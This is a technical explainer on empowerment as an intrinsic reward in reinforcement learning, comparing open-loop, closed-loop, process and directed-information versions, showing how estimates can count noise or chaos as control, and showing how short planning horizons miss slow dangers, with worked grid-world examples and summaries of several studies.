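The researchers first trained options in a small grid world where the agent had a 20% chance of being pushed in a random direction after each step. The agent had 30 equally likely options and received more reward when a model could predict the option from the agent's final position. Despite the pushes, the agent learned to reach a different small area with each option. But because the number of options was fixed, they could never carry more than log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits (own calculation), even in a world with thousands of reachable places.

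### The "dangerous" grid world

Gregor and colleagues then built a world in which fixed action sequences should do especially badly. A narrow corridor leads into an open square of cells coloured like a chessboard. Only left and right are safe on one colour, and only up and down on the other. Any other action sends the agent to the top-left corner, where it has only a small chance of escaping at each step. Safe moves also sometimes fail and leave the agent where it was.

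An agent that checks the colour before each move can always pick a safe action. A fixed script can't adjust when a move fails, so its next action is the wrong kind for the colour. If a safe move failed one time in five, even the best six-step script would have only about a 33% chance of avoiding the trap (own calculation, with an assumed failure rate).

Gregor and colleagues used the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to calculate the exact open-loop empowerment of every cell for scripts of one to six steps. The values inside the square were low and fell as the scripts got longer. The highest values were in the corridor, so an agent guided by them would stay there and avoid the square. The closed-loop options they trained in the same world learned to reach different parts of the square.

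This reverses the usual effect of a longer horizon. In a safe world, more steps can only add reachable places, but here they add chances to fall into the trap. Gregor and colleagues write that closed-loop empowerment in this world grows quadratically with option length. Quadratic growth fits the number of reachable cells better than it fits empowerment, which is measured on a logarithmic scale.

They anticipate the complaint that the example is contrived. They point out that people walk and drive through cities quite safely, but anyone who fixed their sequence of movements in advance would almost certainly be run over or crash.

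### Ordinary grid worlds with random pushes

Fixed action sequences also greatly understate control in environments without traps. In another experiment, Gregor and colleagues trained two kinds of agent in plain grid worlds where the environment pushed the agent in a random direction after it took a step. The closed-loop agent saw its position throughout. The open-loop agent used the same learning method, but its network received only the starting and final states. The table converts their average empowerment into an approximate number of reachable states by raising e to the number of nats.

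| World | Steps | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid, 6 × 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Open grid, 6 × 6 | 12 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Open grid, 10 × 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| Open grid, 10 × 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms, 9 × 9 | 9 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| Four rooms, 15 × 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms, 25 × 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

The closed-loop agent did better in every world, by a factor of about two in the smallest and almost ten in the largest (own calculation). Doubling the number of steps barely helped the open-loop agent, because each extra step also added a push it couldn't see. Without noise, the agent had reached about 403 states in the largest world, so noise took away nearly all of the open-loop agent's control and much of the closed-loop agent's.

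These figures are what two trained networks achieved, and the true maximum could be higher for either. Kwon (2020), in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, gives a reason to suspect the closed-loop column in particular. The learning method behind the table, the same as in the distractor test, treats the whole trajectory as the option. Its reward compares how easy each action is to guess with and without knowledge of the final state:

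r = Σ [ log q(aₜ | history, s_f) − log p(aₜ | history) ]

In a random world, knowing the final state also makes the chance events along the way easier to guess. If the agent could only have reached a room because a gust pushed it through the door, then finding it in the room reveals the gust. The mutual information between trajectory and final state includes a term for this, and the reward leaves it out. The omission makes no difference in a deterministic world, but in a random one it adds up along the trajectory. (Whether that term deserves to count as control is another matter.)

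In Kwon's 15 × 15 grid with 35 rooms and random movement, agents trained with the original reward failed to reach the distant rooms, while agents trained with a corrected reward reached them all. If the same bias affected the experiments by Gregor and colleagues, their closed-loop agents could have done even better without it.

Kwon also added an outside reward of 1 for entering an ordinary room and 100 for entering one special room. Once the agent entered any room, it could go no further. The best plan was to head for the special room and, if bad luck put it out of reach, enter the nearest ordinary room as soon as possible. The corrected version learned this plan, while the original method and an agent without any intrinsic reward both went to the closest room. No fixed action sequence can express the best plan, because the right moment to give up on the special room depends on what has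 happened so far.

### Process empowerment

Instead of using options, we can let the probing agent react by keeping the individual actions and changing how the calculation handles them. Salge and colleagues credit Philippe Capdepuy with pointing out in 2010 that directed information, a measure Massey introduced in 1990, could simplify the calculation of closed-loop empowerment. They also credit him with an example in which feedback increased empowerment. Directed information adds up, step by step, how much the actions so far reveal about each new observation beyond what earlier observations already revealed. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) starts from the directed-information version of empowerment because it is more general than the original.

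Process empowerment, which Tiomkin and colleagues introduced, is a third version. For a starting state s₀ and actions at times 0 to T, it is

E(s₀) = max over π of I(S_{T+1}; S₁, …, S_T, A₀, …, A_T | s₀)

The measure relates the agent's final observation, S_{T+1}, to all its actions and the observations it made along the way. The maximum is over policies that react to events, each of which gives action probabilities for every possible history. Because those histories include chance events, the measure also counts some noise as the agent's control, as its proposers acknowledge.

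In a deterministic world, the actions already determine the observations along the way, so adding those observations changes nothing and process empowerment exactly equals open-loop empowerment. On the path with gates, process empowerment is 1.58 bits for any number of gates, because the lights and the presses together determine whether the agent survives (own calculation).

In *The Journey is the Reward*, Binas, Ozair and Bengio (2019) treated the observations made on the way as part of the outcome. They measured how much the whole sequence of observations reveals about the option, so two different journeys to the same place count as different outcomes. Their agent pushed three small patches around a 9 × 9 image by applying forces to single pixels, and a patch moved only if enough of the forces on it pointed the same way. The agent had to express a randomly chosen code word through its actions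 until a model with a memory could read the word from the observations. With 256 possible words, this took a median of 9 steps, against 179 for the baseline. The agent sometimes produced the same picture while expressing different words, and a measure based on the last picture alone could not have told those words apart.

Process empowerment needs its own algorithm because the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm adjusts only one set of probabilities. Tiomkin and colleagues call theirs the alternating Blahut-Arimoto algorithm.

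1. Start with random action probabilities for every history.
2. For each possible final observation, calculate how likely each history is to have led to it.
3. For each history so far, update the probability of each next action in proportion to e raised to the sum of two terms. One is larger when the actions and observations still to come have more influence on the final observation. The other is larger when the final observation is better evidence of what has happened so far.
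4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities stop changing.

With both terms, an action scores well if it leaves the agent plenty of control later and also leaves a trace that later events won't erase. Tiomkin and colleagues derive the update from the objective and argue that repeating the update leads to a unique solution.

### A windy bridge

Their first test has the same structure as the path with gates. The world is a grid with a narrow strip of land on the left and a large open space on the right, joined by a bridge three steps long. The water on both sides of the bridge is a death state. The agent can move in four directions. With probability α the wind overrides its action and moves it to a random neighbouring cell.

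Open-loop empowerment is moderately high on the left, drops towards the middle of the bridge and rises again on the far half. A greedy agent that starts on the left therefore stays there, although the right side has far more room. Process empowerment rises steadily from left to right, so the same agent would cross the bridge.

A fixed script might cross the bridge and then turn. If the wind pushes the agent back one cell, the turn comes too early and can take it into the water. An agent that watches its position would turn one step later. Watching its position doesn't help when a gust throws the agent straight off the bridge, which is one reason process empowerment also falls as the wind gets stronger.

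Tiomkin and colleagues averaged both measures over all states in this world. Without wind, the averages were identical, as the theory requires. As α rose, both fell and the gap between them widened. At α = 0.3, average process empowerment was 2.49 nats. Some of the gap may arise because process empowerment credits noise, so its size isn't a clean measure of the value of reacting. The change of shape along the bridge is more informative, because the agent follows differences between neighbouring states and ignores the overall level.

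### A hallway with an obstacle

The second test adds velocity, so the agent can no longer move directly to a chosen position. It can only speed up or slow down in one of four directions, and it keeps moving between actions. The agent is in a hallway with a horseshoe-shaped obstacle in the middle, whose open end faces the side the agent comes from.

A ready-made controller, designed for an empty hallway without noise, always pushes the agent to the right. On its own, it runs the agent into an obstacle from one of three starting rows. At each step, noise moves the agent to a random neighbouring state with probability α. Otherwise, the agent follows its empowerment drive with probability ζ and the controller with probability 1 − ζ. This setup tests whether the drive can steer the agent around the obstacle.

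With a horizon of 3 and no noise, both open-loop and process empowerment guide the agent around the horseshoe obstacle. Empowerment is low inside the horseshoe, where the agent has little room to move, so the drive pushes it out and into a free lane. Once the noise level reaches 0.2, only process empowerment still guides the agent around the obstacle. Averaged over all positions and velocities, process empowerment also stays high across a wider range of noise levels and mixing rates than open-loop empowerment does.

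Tiomkin and colleagues call this effect "empowerment cushioning" and suggest using it to adapt solutions from a simple simulation to a messier world. In a third test, a race, they let the ready-made controller sometimes push the agent off the track. The evidence for steering in the hallway is a set of example paths, without success rates over many runs, so it shows that open-loop guidance can fail but gives little indication of how often.

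All these test worlds are small grids whose states and probabilities fit in a table. The people who proposed closed-loop measures also designed the tests, and Tiomkin and colleagues say they chose theirs to highlight the difference. Fixed action sequences should fail in narrow passages with death on both sides. The plain grids of Gregor and colleagues are a fairer comparison because they contain no traps, and fixed sequences still did badly there. Nobody can estimate from these worlds how often the choice of measure would matter elsewhere.

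### When scripts are good enough

Open-loop empowerment has a long record of producing sensible behaviour. Tiomkin and colleagues attribute this to the earlier test worlds being "forgiving". No single mistake in them was catastrophic, and as noise increased, both the probing and the empowerment values were affected only gradually.

Underestimating control also does no harm if every state is underestimated by the same factor, because a greedy agent only needs to know which state is best. Suppose two paths each have three gates, but one leads to two goals and the other to eight. Fixed action sequences give 0.125 bits for the first path and 0.375 bits for the second, while the agent's actual control over which goal it reaches is 1 bit and 3 bits (own calculations). Both estimates are one eighth of the true value, so the agent still picks the better path. The agent goes wrong when the better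 place lies behind more noise than the worse one, as on the bridge.

If an agent can't react in time, because its sensor is slow or its actions come in fixed bursts, then fixed action sequences describe its abilities correctly and a closed-loop estimate would overstate them. In deterministic worlds, the two measures agree.

The strongest practical argument for fixed scripts is that they require less computation than closed-loop probing. The number of scripts already grows exponentially with the horizon, but the number of histories grows faster. With four actions and four possible results of each action, there are 64 three-step scripts, while process empowerment in its general form needs separate action probabilities for up to 273 histories. For six steps, the figures are 4,096 scripts and about 1.1 million histories (own calculations). Tiomkin and colleagues note that computers can update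 the policies for different time steps in parallel, which saves time but doesn't reduce the number of histories.

One method for continuous worlds treats the dynamics as locally linear, so the computation needed for open-loop empowerment grows only in proportion to the number of time steps. Tiomkin and colleagues expect a similar approach to work for process empowerment, but their own method covers only discrete worlds.

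Learning closed-loop options instead of calculating them brings different difficulties. Gregor and colleagues found that their first method worked with a simple linear model and a small set of options but failed when they replaced the linear model with neural networks. They got it to work by training the policy for a while with the reward fixed, then updating the reward with the policy fixed. With a continuous range of options, only some runs succeeded.

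### Larger worlds

Later learning methods have made closed-loop estimates possible in much bigger environments. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains two policies together. The first learns a range of skills, which are closed-loop policies selected by a vector z. The amount of information that z carries about later states gives a lower bound on the empowerment of the state where the skill began. The second policy learns to seek states where this estimate is high. In each training episode, the second policy moves the agent towards such a state, and then a randomly chosen skill takes over to test how much the agent can do from there.

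The experiments compared the new method with two earlier ones that estimate open-loop empowerment, VIM and LatentGCE. In a walled arena, a simulated four-legged "ant" trained with the new method walked to the middle and stayed there, where it could go in any direction, while ants trained with the earlier methods barely moved. When only the position of a ball counted as an outcome, the ant trained with the new method went to the ball. The ant trained with VIM mostly stayed still, and the one trained with LatentGCE sometimes reached the ball but kicked it into a corner, where it could do little more with it. A robot gripper trained with the new method learned to stay beside a set of blocks, while grippers trained with the earlier methods disturbed the blocks without staying near them.

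The method also worked in Craftax-Classic, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights enemies. After a billion training steps, it unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per attempt, compared with about 5.5 in the best earlier result that Ji and colleagues cite for agents driven only by an intrinsic reward to explore. Reacting is valuable in this game because of the enemies, which the agents learned to dodge and kill.

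The results with the ant and the blocks don't establish that feedback matters at larger scale, because the new method also represents states and collects data differently from the earlier ones. When Ji and colleagues trained the two policies separately, the ant no longer reached the middle of the arena and the gripper no longer reached the blocks consistently, even though the skills were still closed-loop. They also don't describe any random pushes in these environments. Without noise, fixed action sequences and policies that react to observations have the same empowerment in theory, so the earlier methods probably failed there because they learned poor estimates. To isolate the effect of feedback, someone would have to keep the new method otherwise unchanged and hide the intermediate observations from the skills, as Gregor and colleagues did in their grid worlds.

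## When does an estimate of empowerment count randomness as control?

Process empowerment lets the probing agent react to what it sees, but it also counts some chance events as the agent's control. For example, suppose a coin lands at step 1 and is still visible at step 2, when the calculation ends. The agent sees the coin land, but none of its actions affect the coin.

Open-loop empowerment is 0 bits here, because no action sequence changes the chance of heads. A measure based on option labels drawn before the coin lands also gives 0 bits, since the labels carry no information about the result. Process empowerment is 1 bit, because it measures how well the whole history predicts the final observation, and the observation at step 1 predicts it perfectly.

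If the agent observes the full state of the world, process empowerment simplifies to

E = max over π of [ H(S_{T+1}) − H(S_{T+1} | S_T, A_T) ]

The subtracted term covers only the randomness of the last step. Earlier randomness counts as control if the final observation contains information about it. For example, a coin flip counts if the coin stays on the table, but a television's earlier pictures do not count if it shows a fresh random picture at every step, because the last picture does not depend on them.

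An agent's position is also a lasting trace. Suppose the wind on an open grid overrides every action and moves the agent to a random neighbouring cell. The agent controls nothing, but its process empowerment is 1 bit over two steps, 1.62 bits over three and about 4.1 bits over sixteen. In a sheltered corner where the agent can reliably choose among three outcomes, it is 1.58 bits. With a three-step horizon, a greedy agent would therefore leave the corner for the open grid (own calculations).

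Tiomkin and colleagues chose this formulation, even though it includes the noise, because a variant of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm can calculate it. They also describe a "more puristic" version that would leave the noise out.

### Taking the path out of the formula

The purer version still lets the agent react, but it compares the final observation s_f with the actions alone:

average of log₂ [ p(s_f | a₀, …, a_T) / p(s_f) ]

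The average covers everything that can happen while the agent reacts. If the agent ignores the coin, the ratio is always 1, so the score is 0. Tiomkin and colleagues have no algorithm for maximising this score and leave finding one as an open problem.

Whether this version excludes chance depends on what p(s_f | a) means. Suppose the agent has two buttons that do nothing, and it presses one after seeing a coin land heads and the other after seeing tails. If p(s_f | a) comes from watching the agent, the "heads" button always goes with heads, so the ratio is 1 divided by ½ and the score is 1 bit. A search for the best policy would find this policy. If p(s_f | a) comes from an intervention that forces a button press regardless of the coin, heads still comes up half the time and the score is 0.

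Forcing the actions causes a different problem on the path with gates, where the agent must press the button that matches each light. An agent that reacts to the lights always reaches the goal it chose. If it were forced to make the same presses regardless of the lights, it would survive n gates with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The reacting agent therefore scores log₂(2⁻ⁿ ÷ ½) = 1 − n bits, which is zero for one gate and negative for more. With one gate, no policy can score above 0.58 bits, although the closed-loop maximum is 1.58 (own calculations).

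The solution is to intervene on the policy instead of the actions. This means drawing a policy at random before anything happens, letting it react to events, and measuring how well the final observation identifies the policy. An agent can't raise this score by copying the coin, because its policy was drawn before the coin landed. The table compares the measures for one way of behaving in each case, so its values (own calculations) are not maxima.

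| What the measure compares with the final observation | Coin, agent ignores it | Coin, agent copies it | One gate, agent matches the light and picks one of two goals at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history, as in process empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Actions, as observed | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Actions, as forced | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Policy drawn beforehand | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

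Only the last row gives the right value in all three cases, but it requires a lot of computation. With four actions and four possible observations at each step, there are about 4.4 trillion deterministic three-step policies (own calculation). Practical methods therefore learn a limited set of options, which can miss some of the agent's control.

### Directed information

Directed information can exclude the coin without listing every policy. For actions A and observations O over n steps, it is

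I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁)

Each term conditions on the earlier observations, so the coin adds no information at step 2 once the agent has seen it at step 1. The directed information is therefore 0 bits even if the agent copies the coin, while it is 1 bit for the agent at the gate.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* builds on the conservation law that the total mutual information between actions and observations equals the flow from actions to observations plus the flow from observations to actions. When the agent copies the coin, the copied bit still counts toward the total, but all of it belongs to the second flow. The paper's term for this flow is "plasticity", and it measures how much the observations shape what the agent does.

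In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) gave an agent a drive to maximise plasticity. The agent chose between two rooms in a 5 × 7 grid world. In one room its moves worked reliably, and in the other every action sent it to a random cell of that room. It went to the random room, where its observations were unpredictable and so could determine its actions in varied ways.

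An empowerment drive needs to separate the information that flows from actions to observations from the information that flows back, because a measure of the total could not distinguish these rooms. In the reliable room, an agent that moves at random can send up to 2 bits per step from its four actions to its observations. In the random room, an agent that chooses its action according to where it lands can receive up to 2 bits per step from its observations to its actions (own calculation).

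In a smaller test with two states and two actions, Lucas and Precup found that the plasticity drive settled at about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment. Empowerment was zero even though, in one of the two states, the agent could have chosen which state came next. The researchers calculated both quantities for the policy in use, which always took the same action in a given state, so its actions added no information.

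Directed information also measures something different from the original empowerment formula, because it adds up influence over all the observations along the way. Flipping a lamp on or off at random for ten steps gives 10 bits of directed information, although the lamp's final state can hold only 1 bit. A generalised version in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* can be limited to the last observation, but it still takes all earlier observations as known. If the agent turns left at a fork and sees the left path before it arrives, the last observation contains nothing new, so the limited measure gives 0 bits even though the agent chose the path (own calculations).

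The calculation must also include everything the agent reacts to. Suppose an agent reads a perfect weather forecast and opens an umbrella whenever the forecast is for rain. If the observations in the formula include the rain but not the forecast, the umbrella appears to influence the weather. A calculation that restricts the outcome to a few sensor values, such as the agent's location, could introduce this error if it also left the other sensor values out of the earlier observations.

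### When the option is the whole trajectory

The learning method behind the closed-loop results of Gregor and colleagues treats the agent's whole trajectory as its option. Kwon shows what this does to the objective. The trajectory Ω includes the final state, so H(s_f | Ω) is zero and

I(Ω; s_f) = H(s_f)

The term that should remove randomness from the score doesn't remove any, so the score rises when the agent ends up in more varied places, whether by choice or by chance. Kwon presents this as an advantage because the agent has only one term to learn.

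Kwon then divides the objective into a sum over the steps of the trajectory. With h for the history so far, a for the action and s′ for the next state, each step contributes

log [ p(a | h, s_f) / p(a | h) ] + log [ p(s′ | h, a, s_f) / p(s′ | h, a) ]

The first part measures how much information the final state gives about the action, and the second how much it gives about the transition that followed. For the coin, the action part is 0 and the transition part is 1 bit. Gregor and colleagues' reward contains only the action part. With perfect guesses, it averages 0, 0 and 1 bit for the three cases in the table above, the same values as for a policy drawn beforehand (own calculations).

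Kwon treats the missing transition part as a bias that harms learning. If the agent can reach a room only through a move that succeeds 70% of the time, the omission lowers the reward by log₂(1/0.7) ≈ 0.51 bits. For a room that depends on five such moves, the reduction is about 2.6 bits (own calculations). The original reward therefore undervalues distant places.

The experiments support this account of learning. Kwon compared the original reward with two corrected versions on a line, a flat grid and a branching tree. All three quickly reached the maximum score without noise, but only the corrected versions did with noise, which agrees with the results from the 35-room maze.

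Kwon scored the agents by the entropy of their final states, which also counts noise. On the noisy line, a move goes the wrong way 30% of the time. If an agent makes one move, choosing left or right at random, its final position has 1 bit of entropy. Its choice of direction provides only 0.12 bits of information about that position, and the other 0.88 bits come from chance (own calculation). An agent can therefore score high by drifting widely, even if it can't reach a particular place on purpose.

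The maze provides better evidence of control. A failed move leaves the agent where it was, so it can try again, and reaching a distant room takes a series of sensible choices. The corrected reward also succeeded in Kwon's test with the special room, and that result doesn't depend on the entropy score. But the agent had to discover that room first, and a reward for ending up in varied places helps with discovery even when some of the variety comes from chance.

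The transition part therefore seems useful as an exploration bonus but misleading as a measure of control. One could separate the two effects by choosing a target room once training ends and recording how often the agent reaches it.

### Counting outcomes in a random world

A measure that excludes noise in theory can still include it when estimated from samples. Running each action sequence once and counting the different outcomes is enough in a deterministic world, but in a random world this method counts every chance outcome as one the agent can choose to reach.

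Suppose there are 16 action sequences, and each leads to any of the same 16 outcomes with equal probability. True empowerment is then 0 bits. Running each sequence once produces about 10.3 different outcomes on average, and counting them gives an estimate of log₂ 10.3 ≈ 3.4 bits (own calculation).

Repeating each sequence reduces the error, but slowly. Ten runs of each sequence cannot cover 16 outcomes evenly, so the sequences will appear to differ. Putting the observed frequencies into the formula for mutual information, with equal probabilities for the sequences, still gives an estimate of about 1.1 bits on average. A search for the best probabilities, as in the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, can only raise this estimate, because it gives more weight to sequences that look distinctive by chance. With 100 runs each, the error at equal probabilities falls to about 0.1 bits (own calculations).

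For larger samples, the average error at equal probabilities is approximately

(K − 1)(M − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

where K is the number of sequences, M is the number of possible outcomes and N is the total number of runs. Because M appears in the formula, the error is largest where outcomes are most varied. An agent that used ten runs per sequence would on average value this random place, at 1.1 bits, above a lamp that it can reliably switch on and off, at 1 bit.

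A variational bound can fail in the same way if one tests the guessing model on its training samples. With one run per sequence, the model can memorise which sequences led to each outcome and appear to have found real influence. The bound holds on average for fresh samples, so testing the model on new runs reveals the mistake.

Salge and colleagues' block-world agents used this counting method with 1,000 random sequences. The researchers stated that the method assumes deterministic dynamics, which their block world had.

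The same method would overestimate control in a noisy world. In one of the block-world experiments, it estimated 55 to 65 reachable locations early in the run. If that world had contained a machine that moved the agent to one of 100 random locations, the 1,000 runs would have found almost all of them. The machine would have scored about 6.6 bits, against at most 6.0 bits for the agent's real options (own calculation), so a greedy agent would have stepped into it.

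Small samples make random places look even better relative to others. Salge and colleagues point out that the method favours states whose outcomes are spread evenly over the action sequences, because random sampling finds those outcomes easily. They regard this as an advantage, since an agent is less likely to lose access to a place it can reach in many ways, but pure randomness can spread outcomes just as evenly.

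The researchers also tested the method on made-up distributions over ten outcomes. In one of these, one outcome has a probability of 91% and the other nine have 1% each. With 20 samples, their formula for the expected number of discoveries gives about 2.6 outcomes, or 1.4 bits. If the outcomes are instead random and equally likely, it gives about 8.8 outcomes, or 3.1 bits. The estimate therefore ranks the two cases in the wrong order, because the first offers 3.3 bits of real control and the second offers none (own calculations).

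### Rewarding variety

A simpler shortcut scores a state by the variance of the positions that random action sequences lead to. It has the same weakness, because variance adds the effects of actions and noise together, so an agent that maximised it would move towards noise. In the linear channel S′ = tA + Z from the first section, the variance of the outcome is t²P + N, while empowerment depends on the ratio t²P/N. If t²P is 3 and the noise N rises from 1 to 12, the variance rises from 4 to 15 and empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.16 bits (own calculations).

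Causal entropic forcing, which Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed in 2013, chooses actions that maximise the entropy of the system's future trajectories. This entropy can come only from the actions in a deterministic world, but every unpredictable event adds to it in a random one. A television that shows one of 16 pictures at random each step adds 4 bits per step, or 40 over ten steps. The television adds 0 bits to process empowerment because the pictures don't last, but the entropy of the path includes every picture.

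Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, describe a version of empowerment that avoids counting randomness as control. They call it "kicked" because the agent chooses only the first action, and the system then develops by itself. The score is the mutual information between that action and the path that follows. Path entropy would count all 40 bits from the random television, but the kicked version counts none, because the first action has no effect on the pictures.

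This makes the kicked version a form of empowerment with a single action and a long series of observations. The researchers tested it on a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it directly. With a horizon of half a second, the pendulum took about 10 seconds to build up enough energy to reach the upright position, compared with 13 seconds under ordinary empowerment. It then stayed balanced in both cases. The comparison shows that the kicked drive can produce sensible behaviour, but it doesn't test how the drive responds to a distracting source of noise.

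### Chaos

Chaotic systems can have very high empowerment even without randomness. A tiny difference between two actions grows until it produces clearly different outcomes. The formula counts those outcomes as control because the actions determine them when the starting state is known exactly.

Suppose a pointer on a dial doubles its angle at every step, wrapping around after a full turn. The agent can nudge it once, at the start, by up to 1/1,024 of a turn, and its sensor can tell 16 sectors apart. After one step, the nudge usually doesn't change the sensor reading. After ten steps, the nudge can put the pointer in any of the 16 sectors, so a calculation that uses the exact starting angle gives an empowerment of 4 bits.

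To choose which sector the pointer ends up in, the agent would have to set the nudge to within about 1/16,000 of a turn and know the starting angle at least as precisely. Its sensor shows only which sixteenth of the dial the pointer is in. If every angle within that sector is equally likely, the pointer's position after ten steps is completely random whatever the nudge, and the agent has 0 bits of control (own calculations). The 4-bit estimate applies only to someone who can see the simulator's exact state.

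Noise can limit this overestimate if the calculation puts it in the right place. In the linear approximation used by Tiomkin and colleagues, the system amplifies disturbances to its motion by the same factors as the agent's control signal. Noise in the sensor comes afterwards, so the system doesn't amplify it. With W for the variance of the disturbances before amplification and N for that of the sensor noise, a one-dimensional version is

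E = ½ log₂ [ 1 + t²P / (t²W + N) ]

The table shows the effect of greater amplification t with P = 3 and N = 1 (own calculations).

| Amplification t | No disturbances (W = 0) | With disturbances (W = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 bit | 0.66 bits |
| 8 | 3.80 bits | 0.99 bits |
| 64 | 6.79 bits | 1.00 bit |

Empowerment keeps growing as the system becomes more sensitive if there are no disturbances, but it levels off at 1 bit if there are, because the system amplifies the disturbances as much as the agent's actions. A calculation that includes only sensor noise therefore overestimates empowerment in highly sensitive states if the real system also has disturbances.

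Seeking sensitive states can still be useful. Tiomkin and colleagues show that empowerment leads their systems to the points where small actions have the largest effects. For a pendulum, that point is the upright position. They also tested a double pendulum, which can move chaotically, driven only by a weak motor at the joint between its two links. A greedy empowerment drive brought both links upright and kept them balanced. The agent calculated what it could do over a short horizon, acted, observed the result and chose again, so it never had to carry out a long, delicate plan.

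Amplification grows quickly with the horizon. If a one-metre inverted pendulum starts at rest slightly off the vertical, its deviation in a linear calculation grows to about 2.5 times its initial size after half a second and about three million times after five seconds (own calculations). The pendulum would have fallen by then, so the linear calculation would no longer describe its motion.

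## Why does a short planning horizon miss a slow death?

A long horizon can make the calculation unreliable because small errors grow with time, but a short one leaves out everything that happens later. Two states have the same empowerment if the agent's actions have the same effects on its sensor reading n steps later, even if the agent starves soon afterwards in one of them. A danger lowers empowerment only when it limits what the agent's actions can achieve within the horizon.

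### Starving with full empowerment

Suppose an agent on an endless grid has 20 units of energy. It uses one unit per time step, even if it stays still, and dies when it has none left. Food 8 steps away in a straight line restores all 20 units. An agent that arrives on its last unit eats in time. The sensor shows the agent's position while it is alive and a single fixed reading once it is dead. If all its actions score equally, the agent stays still.

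With a horizon of 5, the agent can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. This value stays the same from 20 units down to 6, because every five-step sequence leaves the agent alive. At 5 units, every sequence ends in death and empowerment drops to zero. The agent needs 8 units to reach the food, so the drop comes three units too late.

Adding an energy gauge to the sensor would not change this. The gauge falls by one per step whatever the agent does, so it contains no information about the agent's actions. Like static on a television, the countdown to starvation therefore has no effect on empowerment.

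The table shows the same agent with different horizons (own calculations).

| Horizon | Empowerment with plenty of energy | Energy left when the value first drops | Empowerment at that point | Can the agent still reach the food? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.64 bits | 3 | 0 bits | No, 5 units short |
| 5 | 5.93 bits | 5 | 0 bits | No, 3 units short |
| 8 | 7.18 bits | 8 | 1 bit | Yes, with nothing to spare |
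| 12 | 8.29 bits | 12 | 5.39 bits | Yes, with 4 units to spare |

Let T be the number of steps until the harm takes effect, and R the number of steps the agent needs to prevent it. The agent can save itself as long as T ≥ R, but its empowerment doesn't react until T ≤ n. Both conditions can hold at once only if

n ≥ R

For hunger, R is the distance to the food. A greedy agent does slightly better because it compares the states one step ahead, so it detects the danger one step earlier. In the example, it would react at 6 units instead of 5, which is still two too few.

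The condition also assumes that the food is still within reach when the warning comes. While the value is flat, nothing keeps the agent near the food, so an agent that breaks ties at random could wander out of reach.

### Poison, wear and closed doors

The same condition applies to a slow poison with an antidote. If the poison kills after 30 steps and the antidote is 8 steps away, a horizon of 8 is enough. If there is no antidote, the agent can only save itself by not drinking the poison, so its horizon must cover the whole 30-step delay. With a horizon of 5, poison and water score the same. If the agent drank the poison, its empowerment would stay at the full 5.93 bits for 25 steps before collapsing.

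Damage that builds up can leave an agent alive but permanently weakened. Suppose a floor takes one of the agent's 20 health points at each step, the damage never heals, and the exit is three steps away. A greedy agent with a horizon of 5 starts to leave when it has 6 points, and gets out with 3. It meets the condition and survives, but it has lost 17 points, and it would have lost only 3 if it had left at once.

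An irreversible mistake need not involve death. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player can push crates but not pull them, so a crate pushed into a bend in the only corridor can seal off a room for good. Salge and colleagues point out that with a horizon of one step, an agent locked in a small room can have the same empowerment as an agent in an open field. With a horizon of five steps, an agent in the middle of a sealed room of 11 × 11 cells can reach 61 cells, the same number as outside. With a horizon of 20, it can reach only 121 cells in the room but 841 outside, a difference of 2.8 bits in empowerment (own calculations).

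### A bodyguard that waits for the last hit

In *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton encountered this problem when they designed a computer-controlled companion for a dungeon game. The player, the companion and the enemies take turns, and each can move, shoot or do nothing. The enemies always shoot at or chase the nearest opponent. The companion chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of three quantities: the player's empowerment (weight 0.5), the companion's influence on what the player will sense (0.3), and its own empowerment (0.2).

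In the first scenario, an enemy is about to shoot the player and the companion is in a position to kill it. With the original formula, the companion protected the player only if its horizon was larger than the player's health. The default horizon was 2, so the companion did not protect a player with more than one health point. Guckelsberger and colleagues attribute this to a convention of many games, in which characters lose health without losing any ability until their health reaches zero. They argue that in nature, an injured animal also becomes less able to act.

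They therefore made each character's actions less reliable as its health fell. An action works normally with probability

γ = current health / maximum health

and otherwise leads to a default state, such as the result of doing nothing. Suppose a player has four moves and the option of staying put. Its one-step empowerment is 2.32 bits at full health, 1.53 bits at three quarters, 1 bit at half and 0.5 bits at one quarter (own calculations). Every hit now lowers the value immediately, so even a short horizon registers it.

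After this change, the companion protected the player from injury as well as death. In a later scenario, enemies threatened both characters at once. If the attack would only injure the player, the companion first dodged the attack on itself and then killed the player's attacker. If the player had one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself. The evidence is a few hand-built scenarios, and the researchers chose the weights by trial and error. They call the change a heuristic for short horizons and say supportive behaviour does not depend on it.

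The method works here because the companion can deal with the threat within two steps, even though the player's death lies further off. The hungry agent's food, however, is beyond the horizon. If the agent's actions worked with probability energy/20, its empowerment would fall from the first step, but by the same amount whichever way it moved, so it could detect the danger early but not which direction to go.

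Weakening an agent's abilities as its energy falls can make starvation more likely if the abilities weaken in the world and not just in the calculation. An agent whose moves fail more often as its energy falls can cover only about 1.8 cells on average with its last 8 units, and would need to set out with about 18 units to average 8 cells (own calculations). If the weakness exists only in the calculation, the agent keeps its real abilities but underestimates them whenever its health is low. In both cases, the designer has to know which variable represents health.

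### Is empowerment a better warning than a fuel gauge?

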